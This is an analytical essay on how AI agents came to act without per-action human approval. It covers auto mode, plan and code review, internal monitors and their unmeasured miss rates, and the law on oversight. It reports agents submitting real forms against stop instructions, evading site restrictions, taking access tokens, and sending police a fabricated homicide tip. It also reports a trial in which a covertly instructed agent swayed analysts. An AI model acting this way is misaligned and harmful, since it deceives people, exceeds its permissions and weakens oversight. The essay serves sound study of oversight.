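The table shows how these products divided decisions between the user, the developer and the model.

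| Product | Default | What stays with the user | What can be switched off or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use, 2024 | Depends on the developer's program | Whatever the developer builds in | The developer decides |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent, 2025 | The model asks before consequential actions | Entering login details; supervision in sensitive settings | A user setting to turn confirmations off is unconfirmed |
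| Claude for Chrome | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed when Claude acts without asking | The user can choose to let it act without asking |
| GPT-5.4 computer use, 2026 | The model follows OpenAI's and the developer's policies | Unconfirmed | Developers can customise their policy; end users couldn't at launch |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, 2026 | ChatGPT may ask for site access and confirmation | Entering login details in a secure form | Unconfirmed |

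In the Atlas browser, the ChatGPT sidebar can explain pages and draft text, but OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* tells users to switch to Agent mode for clicking and navigation. By switching, users give the agent general permission to act without seeing what it will later submit.

### Forms sent to real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes Claude models submitting forms, exploiting software flaws and getting around restrictions on real websites, mostly during tests.

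On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms.

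The police said their system flagged the tip as spam and it never reached their crime centre. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a US State Department spokesman said Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications on the department's public website. All 20 were incomplete, so the State Department didn't process them.

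Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two other cases in which an agent misjudged the final step. In one evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

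The published accounts of these runs mention instructions to the models but not a person who had to approve a form before it was sent. Whether any run included such a step is unconfirmed. Like the instruction Lemkin gave Replit's agent, the instruction for Haiku to stop worked only if the model followed it and recognised when to stop.

Asking the user for confirmation could have prevented the police tip. If the question had shown the text and its destination, the user would have had little trouble refusing to send invented evidence about a homicide. Confirmation might have helped less when Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly, because most people would see that request as an ordinary way to get public data.

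Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures reliably caught such behaviour. New measures blocked every reported case in Anthropic's tests, though blocking known cases is weaker evidence that they work than blocking new ones. Search Engine Journal noted that the report announced no change to customers' web access in Claude products.

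### Auto mode reaches most Claude apps

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that, the following week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations.

Anthropic said it had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the data it published with the notice covered only Claude Code. The prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs included browser tasks that the agent completed from screenshots, and no attack succeeded in auto mode. That test doesn't show how well the reviewer catches mistakes the agent makes without being attacked, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

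Clicks may also be harder for a second model to judge. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, but a model reviewing clicks needs information about the page. What the reviewer receives in the other Claude apps is unconfirmed.

Browser and coding agents both moved away from step-by-step approval because it interrupted long tasks. Coding agents asked users to approve individual commands until users saved permissions or turned the prompts off. OpenAI's browser agents had fewer prompts to remove because, from the beginning, they let the model take routine steps and asked users about the outcome. With the change in Anthropic's notice, most Claude apps moved closer to the arrangement in Claude Code.

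Users of OpenAI's products still approve access to a site when ChatGPT asks for it, and confirm consequential actions that the model recognises as such. They also still enter their own passwords. These requests are less frequent than approvals for every click, and they can concern things the user understands, such as an account, a recipient or a price. It is unconfirmed whether Claude apps in auto mode still always require the user's confirmation for a purchase or an outgoing message.

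## What people still check when they no longer approve each action

A developer who works in auto mode can still approve the agent's plan, settle questions of method during the work and review the finished code. Companies that run many agents also have staff who investigate what their monitoring software flags. These checks involve fewer decisions than permission prompts did, so people have more time for each decision, but the extra time helps only if they can see a problem while they can still act on it.

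### Plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The company interprets this as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

A plan should be easier to judge than a command. It usually describes the work in ordinary language and comes up once per task, so approving it is less likely to become routine. Nothing in it has run yet, so little is lost by sending it back. It also concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than any reviewer. *Trustworthy agents* explains that Anthropic introduced plan mode because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Users can edit the plan as well as approve it, and can still step in once the work has begun. Anthropic found that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

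That finding also suggests that many rejections express a preference. A user may want a smaller change or a different library, or may notice from the plan that their own request was unclear. If 2 in 1,000 plans were dangerous, at least 388 of the 390 that users rejected would be harmless, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many dangerous plans users catch.

Anthropic did not publish the reasons for the rejections. It put dangerous commands into permission prompts in an experiment with paid testers, but reported no similar test with dangerous steps in plans. People who see plans may also be unusual, since someone who asks for a plan probably expects to discuss it.

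A plan can't include what the agent has yet to discover. In the example session from the first section, the agent found that a library was missing only after it had edited `auth.ts` and run the tests again. A plan written at the start would have mentioned the edit and perhaps the push, but not the installation. Alexey Grigorev lost his database because of a related problem. The proposal he agreed to didn't show that `terraform destroy` now covered his live system. Approving a plan gives the user more say over the direction of the work, but little protection against a step whose effects the plan doesn't describe.

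### Finished code

Many teams now let the agent work uninterrupted until it produces a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. One Adobe team keeps pricing and promotional pages up to date for more than 90 countries. Anthropic reports that the team's agents build and check the pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished pull requests.

This kind of review has advantages over a permission prompt. The reviewer sees the whole change, can read it when convenient and can usually undo it later. But if the agent deleted a database or leaked a password while writing the code, the review comes too late to prevent the damage.

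*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to each merge twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

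| Measure | Before the rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

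Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. AI use accounts for only part of that increase, because developers chose when to start and other things changed at the company in the same months. With stricter controls, He and colleagues estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People were therefore doing more reviewing than before, but the code that went in without it had grown about ninefold. (The developer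 who gave the agent the task may still have read the code.)

An approval without comment is as hard to interpret as a "yes" to a permission prompt. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have opened the file. Approvals without comment, the quickest kind of review, roughly doubled for the median reviewer, while commented reviews stayed at about three a month. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

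Some of the results are more encouraging and suggest that when reviewers did look at an agent's code, they didn't approve it without scrutiny. AI-written pull requests were just as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

Quality showed no sharp drop either. The merge rate (the share of pull requests that developers accept into the shared code) fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

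It is unclear how good the reviews were. Merge rates are a poor measure of review quality if reviewers have become more lenient or have handed the job to software. Reverts only reflect faults that somebody has noticed, and they miss slow damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. He et al. concluded that quality had not dropped suddenly, but they could not rule out hidden problems. To check for those, they would need records of defects and outages, and preferably a test with planted faults.

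The company is also a single, favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. But The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too.

### Decisions about method

People who hand over work to an agent often expect to keep the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, published on 27 October 2026, reports a randomised trial of whether they do. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The analysts had to estimate whether an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end the programme.

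The analysts had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told it to argue for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent also had to be honest, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

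The analysts took the agent's side in 86% of the choices. Without any influence the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin toss had nothing to do with what an analyst already believed. Suppose that analysts simply adopted the agent's option in a share *s* of choices and otherwise decided independently, matching it half the time by chance. Then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86,

which gives *s* = 0.72. On this simple model, the agent settled nearly three choices in four.

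The effect was similar for all four choices, ranging from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Having an opinion beforehand helped only a little. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

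Most of the analysts did not report the agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* says that 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one written explanation, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% credited it. In a later questionnaire, 52% of respondents thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Obozrevatel notes that the agent had influenced this group about as much as the others. A manager would therefore have learned very little by asking these analysts whether they had made the decisions themselves.

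The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the evidence for this effect is weak. On an overall measure of the recommendation, the one-sided p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large in the expected direction if the agent had no effect) was 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' backgrounds, and 0.037 without adjustment. When the analysts made their recommendation, they already had a numerical estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for persuasion. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, so the agent could have affected the recommendation by influencing the estimate.

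Either option in this trial was defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. An analyst with no firm view could reasonably accept a good argument for one side. The trial measured the agent's influence, but it did not directly measure how many bad suggestions experts would have caught. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro asked 3,132 people hard questions and always let them say that they didn't know. People who saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI said "I don't know" much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. These participants were answering questions rather than doing their own professional work, so experts may be harder to mislead.

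The trial has other limits. It covered one task, and the agents were set up to push harder than they normally would. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the registration protects less against choosing the analysis to suit the results.

The agent may also have improved the work. The 50 analysts who used it finished in a median of 65 minutes, and 3 of them made a serious error of method. The 11 who chose to work without an agent took 90 minutes, and 6 of them made such an error. Mediafax points out that the second group had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show what the agent contributed.

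More permission prompts would not have helped these analysts, who were present at every decision and free to choose either way. A safety classifier would not have blocked anything, since neither option was harmful. It would be more promising to have the agent make the case for both options, or to have analysts write down their choice and their reasons before asking the agent. The 60% reversal rate suggests that writing down a choice first would not be enough by itself.

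### Fifty cases a week

Anthropic's research and engineering agents take so many actions that people could approve only a tiny fraction of them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how well they oversee their agents, and gave Anthropic's figures as a first example. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

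One monitor checks every action before it runs. A second system later checks the records of the agents' work for problems that develop gradually or involve several agents.

| Stage | Reported figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that the first monitor checked | More than 1 billion in August | About 32 million a day |
| Decisions that it blocked | One in 47,000 | About 21,000 in August |
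| Transcripts that the second system flagged for further automated review | About 100,000 a week | One or two in every 1,000 transcripts |
| Cases that reached a person | About 50 a week | One in 2,000 flagged transcripts |

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the flag rate, which we can use to estimate the share that a person sees. If 100,000 flagged transcripts are one or two in every 1,000, the system reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Fifty cases would then be between one in a million and one in two million.

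At 50 a week, people received about 220 cases in August, or one for every 4.5 million decisions. Together, the two estimates imply only two to five decisions per transcript, which seems too few because agents often make dozens of tool calls on one job. The second system may split long jobs into short transcripts or cover agents whose decisions aren't included in the billion. Under either estimate, people directly see almost none of the work.

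Human review is still useful here, and of all the arrangements that have replaced the permission prompt, this one gives people the best conditions for careful reading. Fifty cases a week is ten per working day for the whole company, fewer than the number of permission prompts many developers get on their own. Even at an hour each, the cases would take little more than one person's working week. The software has also picked them out as the most serious, so the reviewer doesn't have to look for one bad action among a thousand good ones.

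The weakness of this kind of review is that the person can judge only what the software passes on. If the system flagged 90% of harmful transcripts and ranked half of those among the top 50, a reviewer who read only the top 50 and made no mistakes would catch only 45% of the harmful transcripts. Anthropic's figures count what the monitors blocked and flagged, but not what they missed. The figure of one in 47,000 could therefore result from an excellent monitor watching well-behaved agents or from a poor monitor missing bad behavior.

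The block rate also looks low compared with that of auto mode's classifier, which in March wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a billion decisions would produce four million wrongful blocks. The internal monitor must either have a much higher threshold for blocking or count many trivial steps as decisions.

People also see these cases after the agent has acted. They can repair damage, revoke an agent's access or improve the monitor, but only the first monitor, which works without them, can prevent damage. Reviews after the fact can also take a long time. Anthropic took more than two months to find the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to the Philadelphia police, though it is unconfirmed whether these monitors covered that run.

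Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so they can verify its safety practices and track measurements like these. An outsider could measure the missing catch rate by planting harmful actions and counting how many reach a person.

### What careful checking takes

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh describe a computational biology laboratory they observed while it was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. Its scientists had the time and knowledge to check the agents properly, because checking was their job and they knew the work thoroughly.

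The team still nearly missed an error in one task, where an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages. The agent produced a tidy file with figures inside the permitted range, and the team first counted this as a success. When they checked the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

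Checking the result alone, as many people do with finished code that passes its tests, would not have revealed this. Checking the steps takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents were asked which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east, a question with a two-word answer. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

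Passi and Singh call this work auditing, and distinguish it from monitoring an agent while it runs and from steering it beforehand. The laboratory's lead researcher could monitor the agent at a glance, without reading any code, by looking at a graph of how a fly's left and right legs moved. A walking fly moves them in turn, so the graph should show alternating waves. If it doesn't, the analysis has gone wrong somewhere.

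The shortcut could miss an indexing error. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. If an agent moves data from one to the other without correcting for this, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame, but the code still runs without errors and the waves still alternate. A quick visual check can catch a large class of errors, but only the ones somebody thought of when choosing what to display.

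Steering was difficult because the scientist had to decide how much to tell the agent in advance. The agent had to invent much of the method if the prompt was short, but writing a prompt that specified the method meant doing a good part of the work already. The laboratory's supervisor worried that a detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. That wouldn't matter outside a test, but few users will write out every step of a task they are delegating to save time.

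Passi and Singh conclude that a person needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. Companies tend to supply the last of these, because a confirmation prompt or a pause button is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. They write that "a pause button does not help" unless the user can tell when to press it.

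Their evidence is a few cases from a single laboratory, so it gives no error rates. But these were experts who were looking for mistakes and had the full record available, which makes it hard to blame ordinary users' failures on carelessness or ignorance alone.

### What the law asks for

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A separate provision requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people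 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Its closest requirement covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The duties apply to AI put to listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure and policing, and to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. They don't cover a coding agent that repairs a failing test, though they could cover the same agent if a company used it to rank job applicants. Most of the agents in this history would therefore not have come under Article 14.

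The requirement is also not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued against rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, saying they might not make anyone safer. Such rules would have been inconvenient for Anthropic, which was about to release auto mode, but its later experiment supports the argument, because requiring approval achieves little if people approve most dangerous commands.

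The other half of Anthropic's argument is that experienced users watch the agent instead. This half is weaker, because longer turns alone could explain the rise in interruptions. Even if approving every action doesn't work, that doesn't show that watching does. A lawmaker who accepted Anthropic's advice would still need a way to find out whether people can stop a harmful action in time.

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green raised a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use, for example in decisions about benefits or bail. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and seldom improve the final decision. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the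 promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use.

Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review that justification. For coding agents, this would mean testing reviewers with planted errors before relying on their oversight. Anthropic reported such a test of permission prompts only in August 2026, more than a year after it released Claude Code.

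Green was writing about decisions that affect people's lives, where a human decision-maker may be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. For example, someone who loses a benefit can question an official and appeal to them. That reason for involving a person hardly applies to a shell command, where the main purpose of asking for approval is to prevent damage.

### When the person is in the loop only on paper

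One way to test whether a person's approval matters is to ask what would change if software approved everything instead. In Anthropic's experiment, this would have let through 143 more of the 1,053 dangerous commands without the classifier, but only 6 more with it. Nobody has published the figures needed to make this comparison for plans or code review.

Agents' actions go unchecked more often than you would expect from an organisation chart. A reviewer may approve a pull request unread to clear the queue, or a user may be shown only the first of several commands in an approval prompt. Someone may be asked for approval only after the action has finished, and an employee who sees the danger may have no authority to stop the work. In each case, the company can truthfully say that a person approved the action or was responsible for overseeing it.

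In a 2019 article, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Passi and Singh apply the term to users of AI agents, whom vendors describe as being in control even when the product gives them few ways to exercise that control.

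The description doesn't fit every accident. Grigorev had turned off the prompts himself, knew the tool well and accepted the blame. The description fits better when a company tells its staff to review everything an agent produces but gives them twice as much to review and no extra time. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may stop an agent, cancel its access or make it redo the work, and count this as part of those people's jobs.

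## Whether each step led to the next

In 2023, Auto-GPT's developers advised users against letting the agent run without approval. By December 2026, a new Claude Code session in a terminal or VS Code started that way, with a second model as reviewer, unless someone had chosen another mode. One explanation is that each relaxation made the next one easier to accept. As an argument, it has three premises:

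1. Each relaxation was small compared with the arrangement before it.
2. Vendors justified each relaxation by the practice that the previous one had created.
3. Few people would have accepted the result at the start.

The legal scholar Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you find appealing makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. Critics of slippery-slope arguments say that people can always stop at the next step. Volokh answers that the people who take the next step may not be the ones who took the first, so a sensible line between the two decisions helps only if those others are likely to stop there.

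### How well the premises fit the history

The first premise fits badly, because vendors offered an agent that never asks for approval almost from the beginning rather than working up to one. Auto-GPT users could turn off every approval prompt within weeks of its release, and Cursor added YOLO mode about three weeks after releasing its agent. The default settings changed more slowly.

The effect of the August 2026 change also depends on which mode a user had been using. Someone who moved from Manual mode to auto mode would see almost no approval prompts. But a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which had no check, so auto mode would add one.

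The second premise holds for some steps and not for others.

| Step | Reason the vendor gave | Did it build on an earlier relaxation? |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT's continuous mode, 2023 | The project wanted a fully autonomous agent | No |
| Cursor's YOLO mode, December 2024 | None | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Code's sandbox, October 2025 | People tired of answering prompts | No, the prompts themselves were the problem |
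| Auto mode as an option, March 2026 | Some users skipped all prompts, and users approved 93% of the rest | Yes, since it was meant to replace bypass mode |
| Auto mode as the default, August 2026 | Approval rates, broad allow rules, use of bypass mode and new safety tests | Partly |
| Refusals instead of some prompts, October and November 2026 | Unattended sessions and scheduled jobs stopped at the prompt | Yes |

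The last row is the clearest case of one step leading to the next. Once agents could work for hours without asking, people left them unattended, and the few remaining prompts became a nuisance because nobody was there to answer them. Anthropic replaced those prompts with refusals, which reduced the person's part in the decision but kept the limit on the agent in place or made it stricter. Someone making a slippery-slope argument about "less oversight" can easily miss that difference.

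The third premise is hard to test, because nobody could accept or refuse auto mode in 2023. One company's experience counts against it. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Nuro considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let engineers skip permissions entirely. A staff engineer there, Kai Zhou, began building a substitute before auto mode came out. Nuro welcomed auto mode even though it had refused the looser arrangement.

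Vorwerck's article is Anthropic marketing, so it doesn't show how many companies felt the same. Anthropic's statements from March and August are better evidence that each step led to the next.

### How the standard of comparison moved

In March 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode mainly with bypass mode and conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action.

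In August, Anthropic said it had spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". It concluded that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. A week later it made auto mode the default, less than five months after the March launch.

The two statements are consistent, because a reviewer can be better than no review and better than an average user, but worse than a careful one. In March, the comparison with careful users had been a reason for caution. The announcement's main comparison no longer included them. They came up only at the end, in the advice to review high-stakes production changes in person.

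Using the average user as the standard wasn't completely new either. Anthropic had already mentioned in its March post that users accepted 93% of prompts "anyway", but the post didn't include a measurement of how many dangerous commands those users caught. The August experiment provided one, so part of the shift came from new evidence.

Anthropic's defence is that a default has to serve the people who will actually use it, most of whom don't review carefully. The argument can be made precise. Suppose that a share *q* of users are careful and catch a share *c* of dangerous commands, that the others catch a share *h*, and that auto mode catches a share *a*. If everyone meets dangerous commands equally often, manual approval catches more overall only when

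*q* > (*a* − *h*) / (*c* − *h*).

In the experiment, auto mode's catch rate was 89% and ordinary users' was 13.6%. If careful users caught everything, they would have to make up more than 87% of all users before Manual mode became the safer default. With auto mode's March rate of 83%, they would still have to make up more than 80%.

The defence is strong for plainly dangerous commands, but much less certain for actions that are wrong only because the user didn't want them. In AmPermBench, an independent test built from deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode caught 19% of the changes that went too far. If ordinary users still caught 13.6%, the threshold would fall to about 6%. Users' real catch rate on such requests is unknown, and it could be higher than auto mode's because they know what they meant.

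This gap matters because auto mode's 17% miss rate in March came from a test set of such actions, and that test prompted Anthropic's warning. Anthropic said then that it would keep expanding the test set. It has since changed the standard, but its August announcement gives no new result on the test. The comparison of real sessions partly overlaps with the test, but only for flagged sessions.

People also make better decisions when the prompt is better, as they did with Chrome's redesigned warning and Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt. Anthropic compared its classifier with people answering its existing prompts, but didn't publish a comparison with people answering fewer, better prompts.

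### Which mechanism was at work

Rizzo and Whitman argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that a slippery slope in public policy involves more than one action leading to another, because people normally have to justify what they do. A form of argument may carry over from one step to the next. Anthropic argued similarly in March and August, comparing the new arrangement with what people really do instead of what they are supposed to do. This comparison is a sensible way to judge a product, but it has no natural stopping point. If users stopped reading auto mode's notices about blocked actions, the same reasoning would support removing the notices.

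Volokh describes several ways in which one decision can lead to another, including when the first step makes the second cheaper. He imagines a town voting on street cameras, where 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, 30% vote no because cameras are expensive. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 0.7 × 60% = 42% and fails, while a proposal for plain cameras gets 0.7 × 80% = 56% and passes. Once the town has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, so all 60% who want it vote for it. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the face recognition they opposed, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

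Auto mode's history resembles this. Through the optional release in March, Anthropic gained customers, bug reports and the real sessions from May and June that it used to justify making auto mode the default. By August, Anthropic had built and tested the classifier and stopped charging subscribers for it. A careful reviewer could have welcomed auto mode in March as protection for reckless users, and later found it on by default for everyone.

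A middle position can also fail because it takes too much work to maintain. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh cites the effort of making and reviewing decisions case by case and the risk of getting them wrong. Per-action approval has both problems. Vorwerck writes that once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, a person's oversight "becomes the bottleneck". She reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

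This is the best-supported mechanism, and it helps explain why going back is difficult. Zhou usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks them when he needs to. An agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health told Vorwerck that his company's standard engineering process "is really only possible because of auto mode". A company that has organised its work this way would lose much more by restoring the approval prompts than it would have lost by never removing them.

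Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, while the agent was still asking people to approve its actions. The burden of review therefore came before any relaxation and pushed people towards every step. Each step then added to the burden by encouraging more and longer sessions.

The evidence for changed attitudes is weaker. People often infer that a rule is sound because it exists. Volokh expects this most where the subject is complicated and people trust the institution, and a software default meets both conditions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents were more likely to approve a request when they trusted the tool or its vendor, but that doesn't show that one default changed what they would accept from the next.

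An option can also seem moderate because a more extreme one is available. Volokh cites an experiment in which people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one split evenly. When the researchers added an expensive model, people preferred the mid-priced camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a "middle ground" between manual review and no protection, which would have been harder to do if bypass mode hadn't existed. Bypass mode plausibly made auto mode seem more moderate, but an experiment on cameras is weak evidence about permission settings.

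Users' tolerance of small changes is the weakest explanation. Cursor's users complained when the allowlist disappeared, and Anthropic announced the largest change, the new default, in a long public post. Cursor did announce YOLO mode in a single line, though, and few users probably read the November note about letting add-ons skip "ask" rules.

Volokh's last relevant mechanism is a mistaken evaluation of the first step. He advises asking whether the evaluators are impartial and whether the benefits are easier to see than the harms. Anthropic evaluated its own product, and extra pull requests are easier to count than rare disasters. Both are reasons to want an outside check, but they don't show that Anthropic was wrong. Volokh suggests that sceptics insist on a sound evaluation while the first step is still being debated, when they have more power to get one.

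### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a related idea while studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers warned about low temperatures before Challenger's last flight but lacked the data to persuade the managers.

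Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". According to the publisher of her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found a disastrous mistake and an "incremental descent into poor judgment" rather than misconduct. Before each launch, NASA acknowledged a sign of danger, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk. It judged each new sign against what it had accepted the time before, so its standard for acceptable risk shifted without anyone deciding to change it.

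Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies this concept to AI agents. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let a model's unreliable output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and they relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He thinks they mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

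A run of good luck proves less than it seems to. If accidents are independent and equally likely in every session, a user who has had none in *n* sessions can be 95% confident only that the rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 750 sessions, the limit is about 1 in 250. At that rate, a developer could work for months without an accident, while a company with 10,000 sessions a month would have about 40. The calculation doesn't apply to prompt injection, because an attacker who hasn't tried yet may do so later.

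Rehberger's description fits many users. For example, one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues stopped caring about permission requests after seeing many similar ones. The description also fits companies that judge auto mode safe because they have seen no incidents. It fits Anthropic's decision in August less well, because Anthropic tested its reviewers with planted dangerous commands, whereas NASA had inferred safety from shuttles that returned.

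Anthropic responded to the false police tip in October by cutting off live internet access in its internal evaluations, which was also the opposite of normalisation. The case resembles NASA's in that the baseline moves. Most sessions now start in auto mode, so Anthropic may compare its next change with auto mode, which would leave the standard of a careful reviewer two comparisons back.

### The case that people learned from experience

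The rival explanation is that nothing slipped. Agents became more reliable, prompts turned out to be a poor safeguard, and people adjusted.

Developers describe sudden improvements in coding agents. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison quotes a team at the security company StrongDM as saying that long coding tasks "began to compound correctness rather than error" with a new version of Claude 3.5 in October 2024. Willison told Lenny's Newsletter that coding agents went from "mostly works" to "actually works" in November 2025. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, checking each action prevents less harm for the same effort, so it is reasonable to check less.

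The evidence on approval prompts supports this explanation even more strongly. If real users behave at all like Anthropic's paid testers, the prompts that the industry gave up had provided little protection in practice. Anyone who argues that standards fell would need to identify a real protection that was lost.

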